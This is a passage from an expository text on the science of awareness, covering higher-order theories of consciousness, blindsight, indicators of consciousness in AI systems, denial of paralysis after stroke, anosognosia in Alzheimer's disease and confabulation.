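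| Case | First-order state | Higher-order thought | Experience, if the thought fixes it | Experience, if the two must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sight | red | seeing red | red | red |
| Blindsight | red | none | none | none |
| Wrong target | green | seeing red | red | none |
| No target | none | seeing red | red | none |

If the higher-order thought determines the experience, the first-order state seems to play no role. Someone with the same thought but no visual state would have the same experience of red as someone looking at an apple. Block argued that this also makes the theory contradict itself. The theory says that a conscious state is one that a higher-order thought is about. In the last row, there is an experience of red but no first-order state, and no further thought is about the higher-order thought. So the person has a conscious experience but is in no conscious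 state.

Requiring a match avoids the contradiction but undermines the theory's explanation. The people in the last two rows think they are seeing red, and they are aware of nothing in their own minds that suggests otherwise. If they have no experience of red, then being aware of oneself as seeing red is not what makes seeing red conscious. The same problem arises if the first-order state determines the experience, so that the person in the third row experiences green.

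Rosenthal takes the first option. He argues that what an experience is like is a matter of how a person's mental life appears to them, and that the higher-order thought determines this appearance. On his account, the conscious state is the state the person appears to themselves to be in, and it need not exist, just as the object of a belief need not exist. The first-order state still guides behaviour and normally causes the higher-order thought. But by taking this view, Rosenthal concedes that the first-order state contributes nothing directly to what the experience is like, and that some conscious states are merely apparent.

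Josh Weisberg also accepts that a thought without a target can be enough for consciousness. He argues that Block's objection relies on a richer idea of "what it's like" than higher-order theorists accept. If the phrase means how things seem to the person, then things can seem a certain way when they are not. But on that reading, the theory explains only how things seem. Anyone who thinks the painfulness of pain is more than how one's mental life seems to one will say that Weisberg has left out what needed explaining.

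Richard Brown, Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux defend a version in which having the right higher-order representation is itself the experience. This removes Block's contradiction, because the person with no visual state is still in a conscious state, the higher-order one. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, notes that in Brown's account the lower-order target need not exist. However, this version gives up the principle that originally made higher-order theories attractive, that a conscious state is one its owner is aware of being in, because nothing represents the higher-order state.

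Each reply makes the theory consistent, but only by accepting that experience could be the same without any underlying perception. Anton syndrome would support that claim if JC or A.M. clearly had visual experience and no visual imagery, but their doctors could not establish either point.

### Sorting signal from noise

Two more recent theories replace Rosenthal's thoughts with computations that experimenters can look for in the brain. Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory starts from the fact that activity in the visual system can come from something in front of the eyes, but also from imagination, expectation, a dream, a memory or random noise. According to the theory, an automatic mechanism sorts these kinds of activity, and a perceptual representation is conscious when the mechanism identifies it as reliable. To see red consciously, a person does not need to think, in words or concepts,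 that she is seeing red.

On this theory, DB's monitor would be labelling a real signal as noise, and A.M.'s would be labelling imagination as sight. The objection from misdescribed targets also has less force here, because the monitor cannot misdescribe green as red if it only labels representations as real or unreal. It can still label pure noise as real, so the case without a proper target remains a problem.

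Fleming's higher-order state space theory describes awareness as the result of an inference. The brain has a model of what could produce its sensory activity, and one level of the model represents whether there is any content there at all, as opposed to what the content is. Suppose a faint patch appears on the left, on the right, or not at all, and that it appears on half the trials. Each side of the visual field gives the brain a number. The numbers have a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 2 on the side with a patch, 0 on a side without one. If the left number is L and the right number is R, the odds that there was a patch are

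½ × (e^(2L − 2) + e^(2R − 2)) to 1

If L is 0.7 and R is −0.3, the probability that there was a patch is 24%, so a person relying on it would say she saw nothing. But if there was a patch, the probability that it was on the left is 88%, so she would choose that side if forced to guess. She can discriminate left from right without being aware of the patch because whether anything was there and which side it was on are different questions, even though she uses the same evidence for both. The second-order model of confidence, which Fleming helped to develop, deals with a third question, whether a choice was correct.

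In a 2006 experiment, Lau and Passingham briefly showed people shapes and then masked each one with a second image. After each trial, people pressed a key to say whether they had seen the shape or guessed it. In two of the masking conditions, people identified the shapes equally well but reported seeing them more often in one than in the other. Higher-order theorists conclude that consciousness can change while performance stays the same. They use this against global workspace theory, which says that a state becomes conscious when the brain makes its content widely available, because wider availability should improve performance. But the experiment relies on people's own reports, so the difference could also mean that people were more willing to report seeing the shape in one condition, and the same doubt applies to blindsight.

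### Could blindsight be faint sight?

Ian Phillips argues that people with blindsight have conscious vision in the blind area, but it is so degraded that they do not report it. *The nature of blindsight* describes the view in terms of signal detection theory. On this view, patients answer "no" because they have an extremely conservative criterion, meaning they require a lot of evidence before they say they see something.

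A healthy person with such a criterion could easily look like DB. Suppose she says "yes" only if the evidence at a location is above 3, and a patch produces evidence that averages 2. She will deny seeing the patch on 84% of the trials where it appears. If she instead has to say which of two places contains the patch, she only needs to compare the evidence at each, and she will be right 92% of the time. *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* explains that experimenters in blindsight studies usually measure awareness with yes-or-no answers and performance with forced choices, so response bias can produce an apparent gap between the two.

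Studies of individual patients lend some support to Phillips. Certain patients do better when asked whether they were "aware" of something than when asked about "seeing" it, which suggests that the wording shifts their criterion. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, replicated the standard findings of blindsight in two experiments with a patient, GR, but a third experiment suggested that GR's vision was conscious and severely degraded. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, studied SL, who had lost her entire left primary visual cortex. She could discriminate the orientation, colour, contrast and motion of stimuli in her impaired field. Whether she seemed to have blindsight or degraded sight depended on how the experimenters measured her awareness.

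Defenders of unconscious vision reply that blindsight differs from normal vision in kind. *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* collects several supporting findings. Azzopardi and Cowey found an abnormal gap between forced-choice and detection performance. A strict criterion reduces both correct and mistaken "yes" answers, and researchers can correct for this. In the example above, relaxing the criterion from 3 to 1 raises correct "yes" answers from 16% to 84% and false alarms from 0.1% to 16%, but d′ stays at 2. A gap that remains after this correction cannot come from a fixed criterion alone, although a criterion that varies from trial to trial might still produce it.

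In another study, Persaud and Cowey used an exclusion task, in which the right answer is any option except the one that matches the stimulus. A clearer stimulus is normally easier to exclude, but in blindsight performance got worse as contrast increased, as if the patient could not override the answer the stimulus prompted. For certain stimuli, patients do better on the blind side than on the normal side. These results are evidence against the idea that blindsight is just normal vision at low strength, but weaker evidence against Phillips, who can say that damaged vision is conscious but different in quality.

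The cases of GR and SL show that a standard test can classify someone as having blindsight when finer questions reveal some awareness. Nobody has shown that this is true of every patient. If it were, higher-order theories would lose their clearest example of perception without awareness, but they would not be refuted. Lau and Fleming could accept that patients have a strict criterion, provided that it operates in the monitor and not in how patients choose to describe their experience. A monitor that has not adjusted to weaker signals after the injury would classify them as noise, and on perceptual reality monitoring theory the patient would then not consciously see the stimulus.

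### Four questions about an AI system

Butlin and colleagues turn such theories into a list of indicators, properties that would make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness. Their working assumption is computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. They take four indicators from computational higher-order theories.

The first, HOT-1, is perception that is noisy or can generate its own content, since otherwise a monitor would have nothing to sort. HOT-2 is a monitor that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. HOT-3 is agency with a general way of forming beliefs and choosing actions, together with a strong disposition to believe what the monitor passes as real. Butlin and colleagues connect this to the way experiences keep seeming accurate. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer than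 the other after the viewer has learned that they are equal. HOT-4, which concerns why experiences feel as they do, is sparse and smooth coding that places similar qualities close together, so that the red of a tulip is nearer to the red of an apple than to the green of a leaf.

Engineers could build several of these features with existing methods. All deep neural networks have smooth codes, and standard training techniques can make them sparse. For HOT-1 and HOT-2, Butlin and colleagues sketch a network that processes sensory data and a set of monitoring networks. Each monitoring network takes the activations of one layer of the first network as input and outputs the probability that the layer's representation is accurate. But a monitor that only outputs this number would not satisfy HOT-3, because nothing in the system would have to act on it. In 2023, advocates of perceptual reality monitoring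 said that no AI system met all the conditions of their theory, and Butlin and colleagues judged no existing system a strong candidate for consciousness.

Some researchers test AI systems for a much simpler property. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) uses the area under the type-2 curve as its indicator for higher-order theories, and removes an artificial agent's model of itself to separate performance from metacognition. This is a reasonable test of whether the agent has a monitor, but not of whether it is conscious.

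Schwitzgebel gives several reasons why a monitor would not be enough for consciousness. Any machine that can read its own memory registers arguably represents its own processing. If that were sufficient, most computers would already be conscious. A higher-order theorist can reply that this is the wrong kind of self-representation, that registers are the wrong kind of target, or that consciousness requires something further, but must then specify the right kind or the further requirement. People also seem to monitor a great deal unconsciously. A speaker keeps track of what her listener already knows, and someone reaching for a cup adjusts the movement before she could notice an error. If these processes involve higher-order representations, not all such representations produce consciousness.

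A further difficulty is that the evidence for higher-order theories comes from people and other vertebrates. Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, raises it against the version of the indicator method that Butlin and colleagues published in 2025, in which each indicator changes the probability that a system is conscious. By Bayes' rule, the odds before finding an indicator must be multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

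P(I | conscious) / P(I | not conscious)

Suppose someone starts with a 1% probability that an AI system is conscious and then finds that it has a metacognitive monitor. If such monitors are 10 times as common in conscious AI systems as in others, the probability rises to about 9%. If they are only 1.5 times as common, it rises to about 1.5%. Nobody can measure this ratio or check whether such probabilities are well calibrated, because there is no AI system that researchers independently know to be conscious.

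Even an indicator that identified consciousness perfectly in people and animals might fail in machines. Computational functionalists can assume that it would work in a machine that preserves the relevant organisation. Biological naturalists reject that assumption because they hold that consciousness requires an organic, living substrate, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*. Koch proposes testing indicators across a range of systems, including lab-grown neural tissue, hybrids of neurons and electronics, and digital simulations of brains. An indicator would be weaker evidence about AI if it behaved differently as the material changed. Behaving the same is a necessary test, but passing it would not show whether any of the artificial systems had experiences.

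## Patients who deny that a limb is paralysed

Doctors could not establish what people with Anton syndrome experience when they claim to see. Denial of paralysis is easier to study, because an experimenter can ask a patient to raise her arm, see whether it moves, and then ask her what she thinks happened. The neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the word "anosognosia" in 1914 for patients who were unaware of hemiplegia, the paralysis of one side of the body. Neurologists now call this condition anosognosia for hemiplegia. It usually follows a stroke in the right half of the brain, which controls the left side of the body.

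### What patients say and do

*The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) describes patients who say that they can raise the paralysed arm, grasp objects, walk and climb stairs. When they try and fail, they often deny having a problem or claim to have made the movement. The symptoms fluctuate, so a patient may answer correctly and then lose awareness of the paralysis a few moments later. A patient may also admit that her left hand is hard to move but insist that she manages everyday tasks without trouble.

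Patients' actions can also contradict what they say. In *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Jenkinson and Fotopoulou mention patients who deny that they are paralysed but stay in bed, and others who admit it but try to walk. Some patients hate the paralysed arm or say it belongs to someone else, and no argument persuades them otherwise.

Clinicians usually test for the condition with a short interview devised by Bisiach and colleagues. The examiner starts with a general question about the patient's health, then asks more specific ones. A patient scores 0 if she mentions the paralysis unprompted, 1 if she mentions it only when asked about the strength of her limbs, 2 if she accepts it only after an examination demonstrates it, and 3 if she still does not accept it. In a later version by Berti and colleagues, the examiner also asks a patient who denies the problem to touch his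 hand with her left hand, then asks whether she did.

In interviews, patients can learn the expected answers if they hear the questions often, and an aware patient may fail to mention her paralysis because she is more worried about pain. Interviews also work badly for people who have lost language, which is common after damage to the left half of the brain. Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2009) point out in *Anosognosia for Motor Impairment Following Left Brain Damage* that researchers have often excluded these people. In one alternative, the patient looks at drawings of tasks that need both hands or both feet and rates how well she could do each one. The examiner then compares her ratings with her caregiver's. According to Beccherle and colleagues, 40% of 33 people with left-hemisphere damage showed signs of anosognosia on this test.

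Estimates of the rate of anosognosia for hemiplegia after right-hemisphere damage range from 15% to 54%, depending on the method and how soon after the stroke patients are tested. In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Vocat, Staub and colleagues followed 58 people with a right-hemisphere stroke and a weak or paralysed left arm. They found anosognosia in 32% within three days, 18% after about a week and 5% after six months.

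In the first days, anosognosia was most closely associated with loss of proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. A week later, it was more closely associated with disorientation and with neglect, a failure to notice or respond to things on the side opposite the brain damage. People who had both proprioceptive loss and neglect were more likely to have anosognosia than people with one or neither. There were a few exceptions, so neither problem explains every case.

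### How the brain detects a failed movement

Most theories of the condition start from a model of how the brain controls movement. When a healthy woman reaches for a cup, her intention produces a command to the muscles. A copy of the command goes to a predictor, which computes how the movement should look and feel. A comparator then checks this prediction against feedback from her eyes, skin and joints as she moves. It produces an error signal only if the two differ, and that signal can correct the movement and make her aware that something went wrong.

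The comparator is a monitor, since it represents how a first-order process is going. However, Jenkinson and Fotopoulou explain that in this model a person's awareness of moving depends mainly on the prediction. As long as she achieves her goal, she may not need feedback to feel that she moved. She therefore feels that she moved unless an error signal overrides the feeling. A command to move counts as evidence of movement, much as a choice counts as evidence that the choice was correct in Fleming and Daw's second-order model.

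Some experiments on healthy people support the model. People feel a touch less strongly when they produce it themselves than when someone else does. This would happen if the brain discounted sensations it had predicted, because a self-produced touch is easier to predict.

A paralysed woman without anosognosia intends to raise her arm, predicts that it will rise, gets feedback that it hasn't, and so knows that she failed. This process could break down at several points. She might form no intention, and so make no prediction for the comparator to check against feedback. She might make a prediction but never learn that it was false, because the feedback is missing or the comparator is damaged. Or she might register the failure without changing her belief about what her arm can do.

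### Do patients try to move?

Kenneth Heilman proposed that patients with anosognosia form no intention to move the paralysed limb. On his account, their comparator works normally but produces no error signal, because no movement is expected and none is detected.

Heilman and three colleagues reported evidence for this in 1994. When someone uses either arm, the chest muscles on both sides normally contract, because each half of the brain controls both. A person who tries to squeeze something with a paralysed hand should therefore still tense her chest. All the control participants did so. One patient with anosognosia tensed both sides when he used his good hand, but neither side when he was supposed to squeeze with his weak hand. Berti and colleagues later questioned whether he had anosognosia. The description of his case indicated that he could squeeze the measuring device with his weak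 hand, so he was not completely paralysed.

Similar recordings from other patients suggest the opposite. Hildebrandt and Zieger studied a 59-year-old woman with anosognosia after a large right-hemisphere stroke. Muscle activity and sweating in her paralysed arm changed when she imagined or attempted movements. Berti and colleagues compared one patient with anosognosia, one paralysed patient without it and one healthy person. Reaching with the left arm normally tenses a muscle at the back of the neck on the left, and this muscle tensed in all three when they tried to reach.

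Patients' behaviour also suggests that they try to move the paralysed limb. NS, a 27-year-old man, had denied his paralysis for more than a year after a head injury. When an examiner asked him to lift his left arm and leg, he strained the muscles in both. He seemed surprised and said "oh, dear me, it's not moving". His awareness improved for a while and then faded.

Adair and colleagues studied four people who were given a barbiturate injection in preparation for epilepsy surgery. The injection briefly paralysed one arm and produced anosognosia. Three of the four became more aware of the paralysis after trying to move the arm. The fourth became aware only after also seeing the result. Adair and colleagues took this as support for Heilman's explanation, since forming an intention seemed to restore awareness. But trying to move the arm also lets patients notice that it fails to move, so the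 improvement does not show that they had formed no intention before.

Most of these studies tested only one patient, and Jenkinson and Fotopoulou conclude that together they do not settle the matter. Some patients may form no intention to move. That would explain why they fail to discover their paralysis, but it is hard to see how it could explain why some patients claim that the arm has just moved.

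### Taking the prediction for the movement

Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert proposed that patients with anosognosia form normal intentions and predictions. A patient feels that she has raised her arm because she predicted that it would rise and gets no feedback to the contrary, either because the relevant brain areas are damaged or because she neglects her left side. Berti and colleagues agree about the prediction but think that the comparator, the mechanism that checks predictions against feedback, is damaged. On both accounts, the claim "I moved it" comes from the same process by which healthy people recognise that they have moved.

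An experiment with an artificial hand supports this idea. In *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008) had patients plan to move the paralysed arm themselves in some trials and expect someone else to move it in others. According to *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* (Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues, 2021), patients had an illusory sense of moving the arm only when they had planned the movement themselves. General confusion, poor eyesight or a wish to please the experimenter should have produced false reports in both conditions.

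A patient's report that she moved her arm is not grounded in the movement, because the report changes with her intention but not with what her arm does. She may therefore be accurately reporting the signal that healthy people also rely on, although in her case it no longer carries any information about the limb.

Garbarini and colleagues tested whether intending to move a paralysed hand affects the healthy one. When people draw lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines tend to bend into ovals because the movement plans for the two hands interfere with each other. The researchers asked patients with anosognosia to draw lines with the good hand and circles with the paralysed one. Beccherle and colleagues report that the patients' lines became ovals even though the paralysed hand drew nothing. Paralysed patients without anosognosia did not show this effect.

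This is good evidence that patients with anosognosia plan movements of the paralysed hand, but weaker evidence that the planning causes the anosognosia. The anosognosia could instead cause the planning, since a patient who thinks her left hand works will really try to draw a circle with it, while one who knows it is paralysed may not bother.

A patient who mistakes a prediction for a movement has failed at what psychologists call reality monitoring, the ability to distinguish what came from her own mind from what happened. Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues discuss this ability in *The Role of Reality Monitoring in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2010). Kirsch and colleagues cite an experiment the same group published a year earlier as evidence that patients with anosognosia confuse actions they only imagined with actions they carried out. This fits the idea that they mistake predictions for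 movements, but it also suggests a wider problem than a faulty comparator, because a comparator checks a movement as it happens and these patients also misjudged their past actions.

Neither version of the theory explains why the belief lasts. A false feeling of movement could mislead a patient for a second or two. But she falls more often than other stroke patients, cannot dress herself, and hears from doctors and relatives that her arm is paralysed. All of this is evidence against her belief, and none of it depends on the comparator.

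### Noticing a failure without revising the belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a patient's belief that she can move her arm depends on the weight she gives each failed attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts out 99% sure that her arm moves normally (odds of 99 to 1). If each failure counts 20 to 1 against that belief, the first lowers the odds to about 5 to 1, or 83%, and the second to about 1 to 4, or 20%. If each failure counts only 1.2 to 1, she is still about 94% sure after ten, and it would take 33 to bring her below 20%.

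There are two possible reasons why a failed attempt to move her arm does little to convince a patient that it is paralysed. The first is poor feedback. She might have the impression of failing on 60% of attempts if the arm is paralysed and on 50% if it works. Each impression of failure then favours paralysis by only 1.2 to 1. She lacks most of the information she needs, and she is right to give little weight to what she has.

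The second reason is that she notices every failure but explains it away. She might think that even a working arm would fail five times out of six because she is tired and in a strange bed. A paralysed arm would fail every time, so each failure again favours paralysis by only 1.2 to 1. Further failures may count for even less, because the same excuse covers them all.

Two early findings suggest that at least some patients are in the second situation. In a study by Marcel and colleagues, people with brain damage judged their ability to do certain tasks before and after trying them. Those with left-hemisphere damage usually corrected their overestimates, while those with right-hemisphere damage did not correct them enough. In *The riddle of anosognosia*, Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier (2013) used riddles with a series of clues to test whether patients also have trouble revising beliefs unrelated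 to their bodies. Those with anosognosia were overconfident and slow to abandon wrong guesses, but all of them found the right answer after the last clue, which gave it away. General problems with reasoning or memory did not explain the difference.

Kirsch and colleagues directly examined how people revise their beliefs about paralysis. They tested 26 people with a paralysed left arm after a right-hemisphere stroke, 11 with anosognosia and 15 without. Each participant saw an object that takes two hands to use, such as a pair of gloves, a knife and fork, or a shirt with buttons. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they could use it in their current state, then had up to a minute to try. Afterwards, they rated how well they had done, and then how well they could do it now. Each participant did this once with an object on their left and once with a different object on their right.

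None of the participants could do any of the tasks. Before trying, those with anosognosia rated their ability much higher than the others did. After trying, most of them admitted that they had done badly. They admitted failures on the left and right equally, although Kirsch and colleagues had expected neglect to make those on the left harder to notice.

The two sides differed only in the last rating. On the right, most people with anosognosia kept to what they had just observed, and only three raised their estimate again. On the left, all but three raised it again. One patient was sure of being able to put on gloves, explained the failure by saying "I just could not do it now", and added that it would be no problem at home.

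Kirsch and colleagues then modelled the last rating as a compromise between the first rating and the observed result:

new estimate = first estimate + w × (observed result − first estimate)

In one version, the weight w is the person's confidence in the observed result divided by the sum of her confidence in that result and in her first estimate. In the other, w is 1/(1 + ν), where ν is a score for neglect. Suppose someone first rates herself 8 and then observes a 0. If ν is 0, her rating moves to 0, but if ν is 1, it moves only to 4. For objects on the left, the version based on neglect came closer to people's ratings. For objects on the right, both versions were compatible with the data.

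With only 11 people and one attempt per side, this is weak evidence for any particular formula. People also used a different object on each side, although Kirsch and colleagues varied which object went where. The main result, which doesn't depend on the model, is that most of these people could say that they had failed, yet many of them predicted immediately afterwards that they would succeed. Those people had information about the failure and did not use it. This does not apply to everyone with anosognosia, since a few patients in the study never admitted the failure.

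### Which connections are damaged

If a single faulty monitor caused anosognosia for hemiplegia, patients should have damage in the same place. Some earlier studies linked the condition to damage in the premotor cortex, but others linked it to damage in the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain that receives signals about the state of the body.

Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, examined scans from 174 people with a right-hemisphere stroke and a severely weak or paralysed left arm. Of these, 95 had anosognosia, scoring 2 or 3 on the Bisiach interview, and 79 had mentioned their paralysis unprompted. Pacella and colleagues used the location of each person's brain damage to estimate which bundles of nerve fibres it had probably cut.

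Anosognosia was associated with damage to three networks, and damage to any one of them alone was not enough to account for it. One links the premotor areas with structures deeper in the brain. The second is part of the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and memory. The third directs attention to things that matter. Damage to the fibres predicted anosognosia better than damage to grey matter, and the two together predicted it best.

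Pacella and colleagues conclude that patients have trouble monitoring their movements, updating beliefs about themselves, and recognising that signs of paralysis are important. The scans support the claim about three networks better than the claim about what each network does, because the study did not test these abilities separately. The patients with anosognosia were tested about five weeks after their stroke, on average. Many patients in the group that Vocat, Staub and colleagues followed had become aware of their paralysis long before that, so the three-network pattern may describe unusually persistent cases.

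Scans of that earlier group suggest that anosognosia changes over time. Within three days of the stroke, it was mainly associated with damage to the insula and nearby structures. Patients who still had it after a week also tended to have damage elsewhere, including in the premotor cortex and structures involved in memory. Perhaps losing the signals from a limb is enough to make a patient unaware of the paralysis at first, but she stays unaware only if something else goes wrong too.

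Vuilleumier's ABC model attributes the denial to a combination of two problems. The patient's appreciation of her arm is distorted, for example by lost sensation or neglect. She would normally discover the distortion, but her ability to form beliefs or to check them has also failed. Some theories explain confabulated memories in a similar way, as false signals that the person fails to reject.

A combination would also explain why some people who deny one disability recognise another. In the group of 58, denial of paralysis was unrelated to unawareness of neglect and to errors in predicting performance on tasks that don't involve movement. General trouble revising beliefs would not explain this by itself, because we would expect it to make patients unaware of all their problems. On the ABC model, a patient who is slow to revise beliefs still learns about problems that produce clear signals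 and misses only those that produce weak or misleading ones.

### Awareness that returns, and knowledge that patients don't report

Cappa and colleagues in 1987, and Rode and colleagues in 1992, found that putting cold water in the ear, which stimulates the balance organs, could briefly relieve both anosognosia and neglect. Berti and colleagues suggest that the stimulation activates what is left of the comparator. It might instead relieve the neglect and so allow patients to notice feedback from the left side. Either way, patients who responded could recognise their paralysis while the effect lasted, so the stroke had not destroyed anything essential for recognising it.

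Missing feedback from her arm explains why the woman didn't know it was paralysed before the stimulation, but not why her awareness fades afterwards. After understanding for ten minutes that the arm was paralysed, she should be able to remember this without feedback. Like the patients in Kirsch and colleagues' study, she seems unable to carry what she has learned into her general beliefs about herself.

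Patients can also regain awareness by watching themselves on video. The video shows only facts about the arm that the patient could have seen by looking down. But she isn't trying to move while she watches, so she has no new prediction of movement to mistake for a real one. The video also directly gives her an outsider's view of her body, which Kirsch and colleagues suggest patients have trouble combining with their own.

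Other patients seem to know about their paralysis while denying it. They respond more slowly to words connected with paralysis, which Jenkinson and Fotopoulou take as a sign of implicit awareness. A patient who says she can walk but never tries to get out of bed may also know more than she reports. *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness* (2011) linked deficits in explicit and implicit awareness to damage in different brain structures, and found that attempting an action can improve awareness.

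If these signs are reliable, information about the paralysis reaches some processes in the brain but not the ones that produce the patient's report. But each sign has other possible explanations. A patient may stay in bed because she is apathetic or because a nurse told her to. A slow response to "wheelchair" shows that the word affects her, but not that she knows why. Some patients also show the reverse pattern, admitting that they are paralysed but trying to walk anyway.

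### An out-of-date self-image in Alzheimer's disease

*What are the neural correlates of meta-cognition and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease?* (Hallam, Chan and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that between 20% and 80% of people with Alzheimer's disease have anosognosia. The range is wide partly because researchers measure anosognosia differently. Some ask a clinician to judge the patient's insight, some compare the patient's answers with a carer's, and others compare the patient's estimate of their test score with the actual score.

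Bertrand, Fischer and Mograbi (2020), in *Response*, explain the condition with a model that also contains a comparator. This one compares a person's latest performance with a stored record of her abilities. If her performance falls short of that record, the comparator should signal a mismatch, and she should become aware of the problem. Damage to the comparator would leave her unaware, as Berti and colleagues propose for paralysis.

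But the stored record can also become outdated. Updating it requires memory, which Alzheimer's disease damages. A retired teacher may be dismayed on Monday when she cannot remember a short list of words in a test. By Wednesday she has forgotten the test, and when someone asks about her memory, she relies on a self-image from ten years ago, in which it was excellent. Mograbi and colleagues call this the "petrified self".

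This account fits the finding that patients lower their estimates of themselves right after a test. It also fits the claim in *The neurological implications of metacognition* (Hulbig, 2026) that judgements about memory can be relatively well preserved early in the disease. The teacher's monitoring works well enough on Monday, but it has no lasting effect. Patients with anosognosia for hemiplegia also admit failures and then predict success, but forgetting is a less likely explanation for them, because in Kirsch and colleagues' study they made the new prediction immediately after the admission.

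Forgetting is unlikely to be the only cause of unawareness in Alzheimer's disease either, since some patients are aware of one difficulty and not of another. Bertrand and colleagues suggest apathy as another possible cause. An error normally upsets people a little, and the feeling marks it as important. An apathetic person may register the error without that feeling and leave it out when she judges her abilities.

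Brain scans have not yet shown which cause matters most. Hallam and colleagues reviewed 32 studies and found that anosognosia or poor metacognition was most often associated with changes in two frontal regions and in the medial temporal lobe, which is essential for memory. However, five of the nine studies that compared brain structure with measures of anosognosia found no significant link. Bellaali, Sulcova and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating the default mode network with deep TMS*, add that Alzheimer's disease damages many regions at once, so it is hard to show that any one of them causes the unawareness.

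### Is the denial motivated?

An older theory holds that patients deny their paralysis as an unconscious defence against distress. Weinstein and Kahn, who argued for this view in the 1950s, thought that everyone has some motive to deny illness. They asked relatives and friends what patients had been like before the stroke. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, they found that patients with anosognosia had used denial to cope with problems more often than other patients had. People also play down heart attacks and cancer, which do not damage the brain's monitoring systems.

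On this theory, the patient has the information and keeps it from herself. Slow responses to words about paralysis would reflect that effort. But relatives who have just watched a patient deny her paralysis may more easily remember other things she denied, which would bias Weinstein and Kahn's evidence. Several later studies found no distinctive personality in these patients, and Vocat, Staub and colleagues found no link between denial and optimism or mood.

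Vocat, Staub and colleagues also list observations that a defence against distress does not explain. People whose paralysis comes from damage to nerves outside the brain almost never deny it, although it is just as disabling. A patient may deny the paralysis of one limb and admit that of another. Cold water in the ear can remove the denial, which it should not do if the denial is a psychological defence. The explanation also fits poorly with the patients in Adair and colleagues' study, whose paralysis was a brief effect of an injection and gave them little reason for despair.

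These observations show that motivation alone is not enough, but they leave open whether emotion has some influence. Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014), in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, tested this by inducing positive and negative emotions in people with anosognosia and in ten people who were aware of their paralysis. Negative emotion made the people with anosognosia more aware of their paralysis, while positive emotion had no significant effect. Awareness improved less in those with damage to the insula and some neighbouring structures.

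If anosognosia protected patients from distress, we might expect them to deny their paralysis more firmly when they felt worse. A defender of the theory could answer that a low mood in an experiment is nothing like the shock of discovering one's paralysis. But the result fits better with what Bertrand and colleagues propose for Alzheimer's disease, that unpleasant feelings help people take a failure seriously. Many patients with anosognosia for hemiplegia show very little concern about their condition. On this view, their calm is part of why they do not learn from their failures, rather than a benefit of denying them.

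## Invented memories and invented reasons

Some patients are wrong about their bodies, like a woman who denies that her left arm is paralysed. Others know their bodies well enough but try to carry out duties that ended long ago. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after an aneurysm burst in her brain. She believed that she worked there, and kept walking out of therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see. A young lawyer with inflammation of the brain searched desperately for her files, sure that a court was expecting her.

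The memories such patients act on are mostly real, and usually of habits. The psychiatrist really had seen patients for years, and her mistake was to think she still did. These patients have amnesia, do not know the date or where they are, and justify what they do with stories that seem invented. Schnider calls the combination behaviourally spontaneous confabulation.

### Memories that do not belong to the present

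*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* points out that patients don't confabulate wherever their memory fails. For example, they don't make up an answer when asked what they did on 13 March 1985, a question healthy people can't answer either. This counts against an older explanation that patients invent memories to fill gaps and avoid embarrassment. Wishful thinking may play a part, since many confabulations are pleasant, but some are dark.

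Schnider and his colleagues devised a test for this confusion. A person sees a long run of pictures and says "yes" whenever one has already appeared in that run. If a guitar appears twice, it looks familiar only the second time, so familiarity is enough to get the answer right. The experimenters then start a second run with the same pictures. Now the guitar looks familiar the first time it appears, but the right answer is "no" because it has not yet appeared in this run.

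Healthy people make very few errors in the second run and answer about as fast as before, even with only a minute between runs. People with amnesia who do not confabulate also do as well in later runs as in the first. But confabulating patients say "yes" much more often in later runs to pictures that are appearing for the first time in that run, even after a break of 30 to 60 minutes. A poor memory or a general readiness to say "yes" should have affected the first run too, so neither explains the increase.

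The increase was larger in patients who were more disoriented. When patients became able to do the task again, they also stopped confabulating and regained their sense of time and place. This makes the test much more convincing than a simple difference between two groups would.

According to Schnider, all known patients with this syndrome and a clearly limited injury had damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region low in the frontal lobes, or to areas directly connected with it. The same region became active when healthy people did repeated runs of the task. Damage farther back, in and around the hippocampus, affects how much patients can store but not whether they confuse past and present.

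Schnider proposes that this region acts as a filter, marking memories that do not concern current reality. His evidence for its timing comes from electrical recordings of healthy people doing a similar task. Between 200 and 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the recordings showed a negative signal at the front of the head for every kind of picture except those appearing for the first time in the second run, the kind that confabulating patients get wrong. Signals related to learning and recognition came later, at 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain sorts memories by whether they concern the present before the person recognises what they contain.

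The filter treats a memory as current unless something marks it as out of date. The comparator for movement works similarly, since people feel they have moved unless an error signal overrides the feeling. In both cases, patients who lose the signal make confident mistakes because nothing makes them doubt. Schnider adds that the brain stores unfiltered thoughts again as if they were real events. This could explain why confabulating patients sometimes remember doing things they had only talked about.

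The signal may have a much older function. Animals learn to stop responding to a cue that no longer brings a reward, and monkeys with damage to this region are specifically bad at it. The psychiatrist likewise kept looking for the patients she expected, even though she never found them. To test the parallel, Schnider's group asked people with amnesia to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. The confabulating patients learned the rule as well as the others, but had more trouble switching when the target stopped appearing on the first face. People who had more trouble switching were also more disoriented.

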